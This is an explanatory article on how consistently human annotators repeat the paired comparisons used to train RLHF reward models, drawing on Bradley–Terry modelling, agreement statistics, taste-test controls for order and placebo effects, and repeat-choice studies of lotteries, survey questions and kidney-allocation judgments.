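# Test-retest reliability of the human comparisons used to train reward models

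## How comparisons train a reward model, and what reliability means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI language models on people's opinions of their output. People called annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which response people will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The test-retest reliability of the comparisons is the extent to which the same annotator makes the same choices when judging the same pairs again, for example whether someone who picks response A today would pick A again next week.

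Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a 2026 course on RLHF, illustrates such a pair with two commercial models' responses to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in neat rhyming couplets. The other is looser and mentions the fish's three-second memory. No fact settles which is better, so an annotator reads both and records a preference. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forced annotators to favor one response. Lambert reports that almost everyone then reduces the rating to one response marked "chosen" and one marked "rejected", so the record is the same whether an annotator preferred the couplets slightly or strongly.

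### From a click to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the whole path for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They took a language model already tuned on human-written examples, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into predictions of the next word, and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and a response. That number is the score, or reward. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to clicks:

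$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The margin is the difference between the two scores. At a margin of 0, each response has an even chance of being chosen. The higher-scored response has about a 73% chance at a margin of 1 and about a 95% chance at a margin of 3. Because the probabilities depend only on the margin, adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

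Training looks for scores that make the recorded clicks probable. For one comparison, with y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the couplets one point higher than the other poem. If the annotator chose the couplets, the loss is about 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the annotator chose the other poem, the loss is about 1.31, and training narrows the gap by a larger amount. Over tens of thousands of prompts, these small adjustments produce a scoring function that also works on responses no annotator has seen.

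In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this stage and no human labels. The reward model takes the annotators' place, so whatever it learned from their comparisons affects how the language model is trained.

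Training recipes have gained many stages since 2022, but the formula has not changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents Bradley–Terry as the standard framework for learning from pairs. It lists the framework's assumptions, including that preferences are independent across pairs, with no annotator effects, and adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

### One label per pair

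To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single annotator label most comparisons. They also asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses at once, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. This produces more pairs, but the annotator doesn't judge any pair twice. A ranking also can't reveal inconsistency, because anyone who puts A above B and B above C has automatically put A above C. Single labels occur outside RLHF too. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) fitted Bradley–Terry scores to a dataset in which only one crowdworker judged each pair, so it could not report agreement between annotators.

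Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite a public chatbot leaderboard where 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modeling, by contrast, a response typically appears in only one comparison. The reward model can still learn because it scores responses by features of their text, so evidence about one rhyming poem also affects how it scores others. Pooling evidence this way can reduce much of the noise, but it can't show whether an annotator would repeat a given choice, because the data don't include a second attempt.

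A good fit to the formula also does not show whether annotators would repeat their choices. Sun and colleagues derive Bradley–Terry by assuming that each response has a true score, that each annotator adds a fixed personal bias to it, and that the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses in a pair follows a bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution, across the population. Under these assumptions, every annotator would always make the same choice on the same pair, and the 73% arises because a different annotator might have been given the task. Sun and colleagues note that the same formula also follows if the randomness lies in the act of choosing.

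The two accounts predict different results only when the same annotator repeats a comparison. At a margin of 1, the higher-scoring response is chosen about 73% of the time. If all the variation lies between people, the same annotator gives the same answer every time. If it all lies within the act of choosing, and the two attempts are independent, the annotator's answers match about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). Two different annotators would also match about 61% of the time under either account.

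### Self-agreement, inter-annotator agreement and validity

Self-agreement is the share of repeated pairs on which an annotator makes the same choice both times. Inter-annotator agreement is the share of pairs on which two different annotators make the same choice. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is inter-annotator agreement and does not measure self-agreement. Validity is whether the judgment measures what it is meant to measure. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) uses the content-analysis scholar Klaus Krippendorff's terms: stability for one annotator's agreement over time, reproducibility for agreement between annotators, and accuracy for closeness to a given standard.

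Two annotators can each make the same choices every time they repeat a task and still disagree. If one likes rhyme in a poem and the other finds it childish, they would disagree on every pair where rhyme decides their choice, and having either of them repeat the task would not change that.

An annotator who always picks the longer response is also perfectly repeatable, but is wrong whenever the shorter one is better. Two annotators who use this shortcut will also agree perfectly with each other. In *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, James (2026) points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious case in *Position*, where an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may answer sincerely and very consistently about a quality other than the one the developer had in mind.

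Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, propose interpreting self-agreement and inter-annotator agreement together. High self-agreement with low inter-annotator agreement would indicate varied but possibly equally valid perspectives. If both are low, the task is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotation is poor. Their own small test did not support this interpretation. Sixteen annotators labeled 200 text items twice for qualities such as offensiveness and sentiment, using category labels rather than comparisons. Two researchers then classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but these classifications did not explain the agreement rates, and the two researchers often disagreed about them. Both measures are still worth having, but they have not yet been shown to identify why a given item causes trouble.

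Researchers also disagree about whether unstable answers are errors. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may simply have a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be defensible. The Bradley–Terry model naturally represents it as a small margin. But they object that the same 75% could come from a person whose choices follow the wording or the order of presentation, and that an annotator with no opinion also gives varying answers. Bradley–Terry converts the answers into margins in all three cases.

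### Random error, systematic error and nuisance variables

*Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI from Stanford's AIMS Lab, uses a thermometer to distinguish reliability from accuracy. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but inaccurate, while one that fluctuates from reading to reading is unreliable. The fluctuation is random error, which has no consistent direction and shrinks when many readings are averaged. The constant two-degree error is systematic, and averaging does not reduce it. For an annotator, an accidental click is random error, and a habit of favoring longer responses is systematic error.

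A nuisance variable is anything that affects a judgment other than the quality being judged. NIST's *Randomized block designs*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the operator, the time of day and the room temperature as examples from manufacturing. In a comparison task, nuisance variables include which response is on the left, how tired the annotator is and how the question is worded. The handbook's advice is "Block what you can, randomize what you cannot." Blocking could mean showing every pair equally often in both left-right orders. Randomizing could mean shuffling the pairs so that the same kind of prompt does not always come late in a session, when annotators may be tired.

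How a nuisance variable affects self-agreement depends on how the repeat is set up. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand response will have 100% self-agreement if the same pairs are shown again in the same layout, and 0% if the sides are swapped. An annotator who always picks the longer response will score 100% in both cases, because swapping the sides doesn't change which response is longer. A self-agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what changed between the two showings.

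*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) tested reliability in a demanding way, by showing annotators the same response pairs again after a substantial delay and in reversed order. Their answers were highly stable. Different annotators agreed much less, scoring 0.37 on overall similarity, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the annotators were rating how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and it may be easier to be consistent about similarity than about which response is better.

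### Correcting for chance

Two coin flips match half the time, so an annotator who guesses on every pair will still show about 50% self-agreement. Chance-corrected measures rescale the raw figure so that guessing scores 0 and perfect repetition scores 1. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was designed for two annotators. In a repeat study, the same annotator's two sessions take their places. If an annotator repeats 68% of choices and chance is 50%, kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.36. The annotator has covered a little over a third of the distance from guessing to perfect repetition.

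The 50% chance rate is itself an assumption. Bennett's S, an older measure that James describes, sets chance agreement by the number of options, so for a two-way choice 68% agreement always gives a score of 0.36. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each option was actually used. If an annotator ignores the text and clicks left 80% of the time, and the layout stays the same in both sessions, the expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Bennett's S is still 0.36, but Cohen's kappa is zero, as it should be for someone who never read the responses.

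Even a sound kappa does not show how instability is distributed across pairs. An annotator who always makes the same choice on 36% of pairs and guesses on the rest will repeat 68% of choices. An annotator who picks their preferred response with 80% probability on every pair will also repeat 68%. The two cases would call for different steps to clean the data.

Small samples add further uncertainty. With 50 repeated pairs, a self-agreement of 68% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 81%, treating the pairs as independent. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. James recommends reporting such intervals with every agreement figure, which matters especially here because few studies have directly repeated AI comparisons, and their samples are small.

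### How long to wait before asking again

If annotators see the same comparison again too soon, they may remember their first choice and repeat it, so the study measures memory. After too long a gap, they may have changed their minds because of experience with the task or events outside it, and the study counts a real change as unreliability.

Published studies give little guidance on how long to wait before repeating an item. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported self-agreement. Fifteen of these did not give enough information to work out the interval. Most of the others repeated items within the same session, when annotators may remember their first answers. The longer gaps ranged from a few minutes to a year.

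Only two of the 56 papers tested the effect of the interval. In one, annotators repeated a task of matching words between translated sentences after a week, two weeks and a month, and their consistency fell steadily. In the other, annotators repeated ratings on a scale after anything from a few minutes to a few days, and inconsistency grew with the delay. Neither task involved choosing between AI responses, so we don't know the right interval for that. Abercrombie and colleagues chose two weeks for their own labeling experiment, and the wait led people to drop out. Of the 30 who began, 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks.

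Fading memory and changing opinions can both make consistency fall over time, so the fall alone doesn't show which is responsible. A third session would help distinguish lasting changes of opinion from random error, provided the sessions are evenly spaced and far enough apart for memory to have faded. The first and third sessions should match as well as the first and second if the inconsistency is purely random error, but less well if people are changing their minds and not changing back.

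## Taste and perception experiments: what shifts a paired comparison and how it is controlled

Psychologists and food companies used paired comparisons long before anyone trained a reward model. Hunt (1993), in *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater*, traces the method to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 lifted a standard weight and then judged a second object against it. The method is now a basic tool of sensory science, the field that measures how people perceive food and other products. Researchers can serve people two identical samples, such as two glasses of the same wine. If people prefer one glass, the cause must be a nuisance variable, meaning something other than the wine. Most of these experiments asked many people once each, so they show what influences a choice but don't measure self-agreement. However, anything that influences a choice can also change a person's answer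 if it differs between two showings of the same pair.

### Position and tasting order

Hunt analyzed a commercial test of chewing gum from 1989. Each of 8,000 people in ten US shopping malls chewed one gum for 12 minutes, drank some mineral water, waited six minutes and chewed another. They then said which they liked better, and ties weren't allowed. Every gum came first as often as it came second, so neither position had better gum on average. Even so, 60.8% of people chose the gum they had chewed first. Hunt cites Dean, who had reported the same tendency in 1980 for fried foods and soft drinks.

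Sometimes the second sample benefits instead. Hunt cites Penny and colleagues, who in 1972 examined 247 paired tests of food. The first sample led by at least two percentage points in 60 tests, and the second led by that much in 115. Penny and colleagues did not give sample sizes, so some of these small advantages could be chance.

The order effect seems to grow as the samples become more alike. In a 1956 experiment that Hunt describes, Mitchell gave people four pairs of whiskeys, ranging from very different to identical. The bias toward the first whiskey was not statistically significant for the most different pair but was highly significant for the identical pair. Day later found no order effect with two obviously different foods and a slight, statistically insignificant one with identical samples, although only 85 people took each test. People who can't tell two samples apart probably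 choose based on some other difference, such as which came first.

The size and direction of the effect also depend on the question. In the gum test, about 54% of people named the first gum when asked which was softer or which was sweeter, much closer to an even split than for overall liking. Only 44.5% of those who gave an answer said the first gum stuck more to their teeth. Some descriptive questions produced no less bias than questions about liking, contrary to Hunt's expectation. For example, 60.7% said the first gum cooled the mouth more.

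In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) told 142 people in Ontario that they would taste several wines of one grape variety, then served each person two to five glasses of the same wine, so the glasses did not differ in quality. People had about 25 seconds for each glass and named a favorite at the end. With two glasses, about 70% chose the first. That group had only 32 people, so the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 53% to 85%.

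In the four- and five-glass groups, the first wine was still popular, but the last also did better than the ones just before it. Mantonakis and colleagues explain this by proposing that people remember a current favorite and compare each new wine with it. If the favorite has a 70% chance of winning each comparison, the first of five wines is chosen 24% of the time, because it must win four comparisons (0.7⁴). The last wine has to beat the favorite only once, so it is chosen 30% of the time. The second must beat the first and then win three more comparisons, which happens 10% of the time.

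Only the tasters who knew more about wine favored the last glass, and they also favored the first glass more strongly than the others did when there were two or three glasses. Mantonakis and colleagues suggest that these tasters compared each new wine with their favorite so far more persistently.

Position in space can matter too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a store and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident while trying to test the influence of smell. They suggest that people may have been following a shopper's habit of looking at everything before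 choosing.

They also acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stockings experiment, disputes the popular conclusion that people can't observe their own decision-making. It argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection can be expected to reveal only the process. On either view, asking people whether position affected their choice is a poor way to find out.

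The standard control is to balance the order, so that half the people taste A first and half taste B first. Hunt illustrates this with a test in which 73% of people prefer Pepsi when they taste it first, but only 41% do when they taste it second. If everyone tasted Coke first, Coke would appear to be the favorite, but with balanced orders, 57% prefer Pepsi. Balancing corrects the total but not the individual answers. Reynolds (2013) makes a similar point about product ratings in *Understanding the Order Effects in Sequential Monadic Product Tests*: rotating the order spreads order effects evenly but doesn't cancel them. If a dataset has only one label per pair, each label still reflects the order in which the annotator saw the responses.

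### Carry-over from the previous sample

The first sample may affect how the second one tastes. Mitchell thought that the first whiskey left a trace that made the second seem stronger and so less pleasant. To test this, he gave half of the people in another experiment an extra whiskey before the pair. People who didn't get the extra whiskey favored the first of the pair, while those who did showed no order effect. Hunt points out that if each whiskey makes the next one less pleasant, the second of the pair should still be at a disadvantage, because it now follows two others. Mitchell's explanation works only if the unpleasantness stops building up after one drink.

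Carry-over can also depend on what the earlier sample was. Reynolds, who worked for the market research company Ipsos, studied tests in which people tried two products in turn and rated each on a seven-point scale. In the 14 tests for which he lists averages by position, 21 of the 28 products scored lower when tried second than when tried first. In one British test of personal care products, product A averaged 5.64 and product B 5.63 when tried first. When tried second, A averaged 5.43 and B 4.56. People who tried B after A were apparently judging it against A. These are ratings rather than comparison judgments, but they suggest that the order of two items can affect how large the difference between them seems.

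The simplest controls are to wait between samples and clear the palate with water or a cracker. When a session includes several samples, the order also needs planning, because a sample might otherwise follow a particularly good one too often. A Williams square, named after the statistician E. J. Williams, balances both position and immediate predecessor. With four samples, it looks like this:

| Taster | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
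|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each sample appears once in every position and comes immediately after every other sample exactly once. For instance, B follows A for taster 1, D for taster 3 and C for taster 4. Researchers repeat the square for each further group of four people. An odd number of samples requires two squares. The design doesn't balance effects that last longer than one sample. For example, A never comes two places before C. In an annotation session, the letters could stand for four comparison tasks, and the left-right order inside each task would be balanced separately.

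Another option is to judge every sample against the same reference. In *Complementary evaluation approaches for sensory acceptance* (2025), 180 people rated how much they liked each of six cucumber varieties and how satisfied they were with each one compared with a reference sample. Tasting order significantly affected the liking ratings but not the ratings against the reference. The experiment covered only cucumbers, and the researchers call for tests with other foods.

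### Fatigue

Two experiments in Hunt's review suggest that judgments change over a session. Eindhoven and colleagues had people rate four meat products and found that the earlier ones scored higher. Kamen and colleagues served between 4 and 12 food samples, and people gave lower ratings in the second half of the session.

Lower ratings do not show that people became less consistent. Boredom or a full stomach could make both samples in a pair less appealing by the same amount, which would leave the choice between them unchanged. Fatigue would matter more for comparisons if tired people found it harder to tell samples apart. Mitchell's results suggest that they would then rely more on the order of the samples, but neither of the rating experiments tested this.

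The usual precautions are to keep sessions short, allow breaks and vary the order so that the same sample doesn't always come late. The gum test's design was cautious in this respect, with only two gums per person.

### Identifying cues and expectations

A label can affect a judgment by telling people what to expect. In *The Effects of Expectations on Perception*, Tyler Williams (2007) distinguishes between expectations that might directly change how the senses or the brain interpret a taste and those that might work indirectly, for example by changing how attentive someone is. In a review of food research, Deliza and MacFie find overwhelming evidence for a pattern called assimilation-contrast, in which people underestimate the difference between a product and what they expected when it is small and exaggerate it when it is large. Deliza and MacFie add that nobody had designed a study specifically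 to detect the pattern.

*Half-Blind Tasting* (2020) describes a way to measure the effect of a wine's price and label without lying to the tasters. People taste wine from two bottles, one showing its supermarket price and label and the other wrapped in brown paper. They write down which wine they prefer and how much they would pay for each. Both bottles contain the same wine, so the author attributes any influence on the stated preference to the price and label. The tasting order would still need to be balanced, because Mantonakis and colleagues found strong order effects with identical wines.

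Hiding labels can increase the effect of other nuisance variables. In Hunt's gum test, half of the people saw the branded wrapper and half received unwrapped gum. The first gum won 58.2% of choices with the brand visible and 63.4% without it. Hunt had predicted this, reasoning that a brand name gives people more information and so makes the comparison easier. But in a coffee study that Hunt cites, Moskowitz found that regular users of a brand tended to rate it higher when they could see the name, while other people did not.

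Lawless (2013), in *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*, describes how laboratories usually deal with these problems:

1. Staff label each sample with a random three-digit code, so a new low-fat pizza might arrive as "Pizza # 357".
2. They prepare the samples in the same way and serve equal amounts at the same temperature, so that the samples differ only in what the test is about.
3. Each taster sits in a separate booth and can't hear or see what others think.
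4. A door between the booth and the kitchen stays closed most of the time, so tasters can't see which product staff are preparing.

*Laboratory methods for sensory evaluation of food* (Poste and Larmond, 1991), a Canadian government manual, lists expectation, suggestion, position, and contrast between samples among the factors that influence sensory measurements.

### Having to choose, and placebo pairs

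Asking people which of two samples they prefer implies that the samples differ. Researchers measure this effect with placebo pairs, which consist of two identical samples. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave placebo pairs to over 2,000 people in a series of experiments, mostly with potato chips. When the answer sheet had one "no preference" option, only about 30% of the American participants chose it. Placing it first, second or third made no significant difference. Offering two or three versions of "no preference" raised the share to as much as 60%. Korean participants chose "no preference" less often than Americans, so the rate depends on the population as well as the answer sheet.

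Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, found that most people stated a preference between identical samples of chips, orange juice or cookies. Fewer did so when they rated each sample separately and the researchers inferred a preference from the two ratings. A six-point scale produced the fewest false preferences, but only because it had fewer categories, which made equal ratings more likely.

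It is difficult to decide whether to offer a "no preference" option. People who notice no difference must guess if the option is missing, and their guesses look like preferences, but many people avoid the option when it is offered. Lawless reports that most practitioners don't favor the option because it complicates the analysis, although some advertising claims require it.

#### Using the baseline

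Suppose 100 people compare two identical samples. Thirty-five prefer one, 35 prefer the other and 30 have no preference. Another 100 people compare products A and B, and 50 prefer A, 30 prefer B and 20 have no preference. The second set of answers needs to be compared with the first, because 70 people stated a preference even between identical samples. We can't conclude that all 80 people who chose between A and B have a real preference.

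A chi-squared test, which measures how far counts depart from what chance would produce, gives 10.5 if we treat the baseline as exactly known, well above the 6.0 threshold for statistical significance. But the baseline came from only 100 people and could be inaccurate. A test that allows for this gives 5.0, below the threshold. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) found that an earlier test based on placebo results produced too many false positives unless the baseline came from a very large sample.

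How ties are handled can also change the conclusion. An article in the trade magazine Quirk's lists three common methods. In the example above, splitting the 20 ties evenly gives A 60% of 100 people, splitting them in proportion to the stated preferences gives A 62.5% of 100, and dropping them gives A 62.5% of 80. The proportional split exaggerates the evidence because it counts most of the people who had no preference as having chosen A. The article recommends analyzing all three answers (A, B and no preference) together.

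#### Screening people and repeating the test

Researchers can also use placebo pairs to screen people. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes removing those who state a preference between identical samples. Kalt's *The power of three* proposes a stricter three-round test in which people compare A with B, compare them again in the opposite order, and then compare two identical samples. The analysis excludes anyone who changes their preference in the second round or states one in the third.

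Kalt gives a hypothetical example with 200 people, of whom 70% choose according to taste and 30% split evenly between the two products. Of those who choose by taste, 60% prefer A. Without screening, the test shows a preference for A of 57% to 43%. Screening out the second group leaves 140 people, who prefer A by 60% to 40%. Under the standard formula that Lawless gives for paired preferences, the full sample scores about 2.0 and the screened sample about 2.4, against a significance threshold of 1.96. In this example, the larger margin more than makes up for the smaller sample.

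The example assumes that screening works perfectly. In practice, screening will keep some people who are guessing, because a guesser will name the same product in both of the first two rounds half of the time. It will also remove some people who have a real preference between A and B, because they might state a preference between identical samples if they think they are expected to.

More repetitions make guessing easier to detect. Hunt describes a 1987 study in which Buchanan, Givon and Goldman asked 180 people in a shopping mall to each compare two colas four times. The same people also took four triangle tests, in which a taster must pick the odd one out of three samples, two of which are identical. The researchers wanted to separate people who could tell the colas apart from those who chose at random. Even four comparisons are not conclusive, because someone who guesses has a one in eight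 chance of choosing the same cola every time.

*Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (Lam, King and colleagues, 2018) compared three types of test using the same 90 people. One test included a placebo pair, another used three samples with two the same, and the third used two pairs of identical samples. As a group, people preferred the saltier chips and the sweeter drink in all three tests, but individuals were inconsistent. Even people who were consistent within one test gave conflicting preferences across the different types. Because the format changed each time, the experiment doesn't show how consistent people would have been if they had repeated the same test.

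Changing the format can also introduce biases. In *Duo-Trio Difference-Preference Test with Two Replications*, 208 people tasted fermented milk products in sets of three, one of which was a reference. They tended to prefer the sample they had identified as matching the reference. Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020) studied this bias further in *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests*, using products that were easy to confuse.

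Trained panels come closest to having routine test-retest checks. Lawless explains that panelists who measure qualities such as sweetness must reproduce their own judgments on blind samples before the evaluation begins. Those who can't may receive more training. However, these panelists rate the strength of a taste, and laboratories deliberately don't ask them which product they like.

### Modeling variable judgments and position

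In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model in which a sample's apparent quality varies each time someone tastes it, following a bell curve around an average. A taster comparing samples A and B chooses whichever seems better at that moment. If the two curves overlap, the taster will sometimes choose B even though A is better on average. The same person can therefore give two different answers without changing their mind or making a careless mistake.

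The model can also include a "no preference" option. Let D be the difference between the two impressions, and suppose the taster reports a preference only when D is larger than some threshold τ in either direction. If we measure everything in standard deviations of D, and d is the average difference in favor of A, then

$$P(\text{A}) = \Phi(d - \tau), \qquad P(\text{B}) = \Phi(-d - \tau)$$

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The remaining probability goes to "no preference". Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015), in *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*, developed a model of this type that uses test pairs and placebo pairs together. In a placebo pair, d is zero, so the answers reveal the threshold. If 30% of people report no preference between identical samples, τ is about 0.39.

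Suppose the same people compare two products with a real difference of d = 0.5. The model predicts that 55% will choose A, 19% will choose B and 27% will have no preference (the figures are rounded). A has a large lead, yet the share with no preference has only fallen from 30% to 27%. That share is therefore a poor guide to whether people can detect a difference.

If people had to choose, 69% of answers would favor A. If all the variation came from changing impressions, two independent answers from the same person would match about 57% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives very similar probabilities because its logistic curve has almost the same shape as Thurstone's.

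Neither model includes position in its basic form. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver added a term for it to Bradley–Terry. Using r for an item's score and b for the advantage of coming first, the probability of choosing the first item is

$$P(\text{first}) = \sigma(r_{\text{first}} - r_{\text{second}} + b)$$

In Hunt's cola illustration, Pepsi wins 73% of the time when it comes first and 41% when it comes second. This gives a margin of 0.32 in favor of Pepsi and a first-place advantage of 0.68, so the order of tasting matters about twice as much as the difference between the drinks. Without the position effect, Pepsi would win about 58% of the time.

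The same first-place advantage has less effect when the two items' scores are further apart. It would raise the first item's chance of being chosen from 50% to 66% if the scores were equal, but only from 95% to 98% if the first item's score were higher by 3. This fits Mitchell's finding that order matters most when whiskeys are alike.

To estimate the position term, researchers need to vary the order of the items and record which came first. *Optimal design of factorial paired comparison experiments* (Goos and Grossmann, 2011) shows how to choose the most informative set of pairs when there are order effects and items differ in several attributes. A single position term may still be too simple. In the gum test, 62.6% of women and 58.1% of men preferred the first gum, and the effect reversed on the question about sticking to teeth. Estimating separate terms for each group or question would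 require more data.

### Finding inconsistency without repeating a pair

If an annotator prefers poem A to poem B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits all three choices. M. G. Kendall and B. Babington Smith called this pattern a circular triad in 1940 and used the number of such triads to measure a judge's consistency. The method works only if the annotator judges the three pairs separately instead of ranking the poems.

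Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so someone who guesses will produce a circular triad 25% of the time. An annotator who has a true order of preference and follows it with 80% probability on each pair will produce one 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). On repeated pairs, the same two annotators would agree with themselves 50% and 68% of the time. Both measures distinguish them, but it takes many triads to tell 16% from 25% reliably.

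Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence converts the count into a score:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{d}{d_{\max}}$$

Here d is the number of circular triads, and d_max is the largest number possible. With five poems, an annotator makes ten comparisons, and at most five triads can be circular, so one circular triad gives a score of 0.8.

A high score does not mean the judgments are valid. An annotator who always picks the longer poem will never produce a circle if the lengths all differ. If the annotator always picks the left-hand poem, the result depends on the layout. When poem A is shown to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A, the choices form a circle. Moving A to the left of C in the last pair removes it.

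Circular choices can also reflect a consistent way of choosing. An annotator might prefer A to B for its rhymes, B to C for its humor, and C to A for its originality, and could make the same choices again a month later. Repeating the pairs would distinguish this consistency from random error, which counting circular triads can't do.

### Applying the controls to written responses

None of these experiments involved comparing long texts, so they can suggest which controls to use but not how much difference the controls would make. Several of these controls don't depend on anything specific to taste and have direct equivalents in response comparisons. Developers can hide the names of the AI models, have annotators work separately, show each response equally often on the left and right, and vary the order of the tasks.

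Rinsing the mouth has no obvious equivalent in comparing texts. Mitchell's extra whiskey resembles a practice comparison at the start of a session, but his explanation concerned the buildup of a taste, so it gives no particular reason to expect that a practice text would remove a position effect.

Position and order usually go together in a taste test, but they can differ when people compare text. Lawless notes that serving two products side by side is still a sequential test, because people can taste only one at a time. Reading is also sequential, but annotators can start with either response and go back to check the other. Swapping left and right therefore balances the layout but not necessarily the reading order. The direction of any bias is also hard to predict, since people favored the first glass of wine in one experiment and the right-most stockings in another.

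Order also affects comparisons of sounds. Hunt cites Allan, who found that people judging which of two tones was longer tended to choose the first. Jamieson and Petrusic found a bias toward the second tone, which reversed when they lengthened the gap between the tones. They eliminated the bias by telling people how well they were doing. Developers could give annotators similar feedback on comparisons with a correct answer, such as which response contains a factual error, but not on a choice between two poems, which has no correct answer.

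Placebo pairs, in which both samples are the same, are the hardest control to adapt to text. Two identical chips can seem different to a taster, especially since Lawless notes that chips vary naturally, but annotators would easily recognize two identical paragraphs and probably realize they were being tested. Developers could use two paraphrases instead, but an annotator might have a real reason to prefer one, so a preference would no longer show that the annotator was responding to something other than the text.

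## The same person asked twice: repeat-judgment studies

Few researchers have asked annotators to repeat comparisons of AI responses, so studies that deliberately repeat other kinds of choices are a useful comparison. Like annotators, people choosing between two lotteries, two political candidates or two hospital patients often have no fact to settle which option is better.

### Lotteries

Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, asked 155 people to choose one lottery from each of 47 pairs. Each lottery had three possible payouts, such as £1, £3 and £5, and the two lotteries in a pair offered the same payouts with different probabilities. Everyone made each choice four times in one session. Afterward, a computer picked one of the person's choices at random and played the chosen lottery for real money, which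 gave people a reason to take every choice seriously. Across any two showings of a pair, people made the same choice 80.7% of the time.

In a longer experiment, 28 people each made 72 choices 12 times, over three days within a week. A person's answers on two showings of the same choice matched 76.0% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, the chance-corrected score is 0.52, compared with 0.61 for the shorter experiment.

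Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, had people make a similar set of choices five times. According to Spicer and colleagues, 89.8% of choices matched from one round to the next. That is higher than either of their own figures, but their averages include rounds that were further apart, and Hey compared only consecutive rounds.

### Candidates and patients

Survey researchers have worried since the 1940s about people changing their answers. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-way question twice within one survey, typically with three similar questions in between. Most questions listed the attributes of two options, such as candidates for office, and asked people to choose one. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer, so self-agreement was about 77%.

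People saw the repeated question only moments after the original, so memory of their first answer could have inflated this figure. Jenke and King think it did not, citing an experiment by Clayton and colleagues with the same design, in which none of the 9,472 participants mentioned seeing a repeated question. Some may have noticed without saying so, but the questions are easy to confuse because they all use the same list of attributes.

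Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions listed features such as the years of life each patient would gain and how long each had waited. In the larger of two studies, 52 people judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers randomized which side each patient appeared on and varied the order of the features. This made the repeats harder to spot and prevented a habit of choosing the left-hand patient from looking like consistency.

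Three of the six pairs were easy, with more than 99% of all answers favoring the same patient, and the other three were contested. Boerstler and colleagues report stability, the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Stability averaged at least 99% on each easy pair and between 86% and 88% on each contested one.

Stability is always at least 50% and is usually higher than self-agreement. If someone picks the same patient in eight of ten showings, their stability is 80%, but only 29 of the 45 possible pairings of those showings match, so their self-agreement is 64%. After accounting for how much people varied, the stability figures for the contested pairs correspond to a self-agreement of about 80%.

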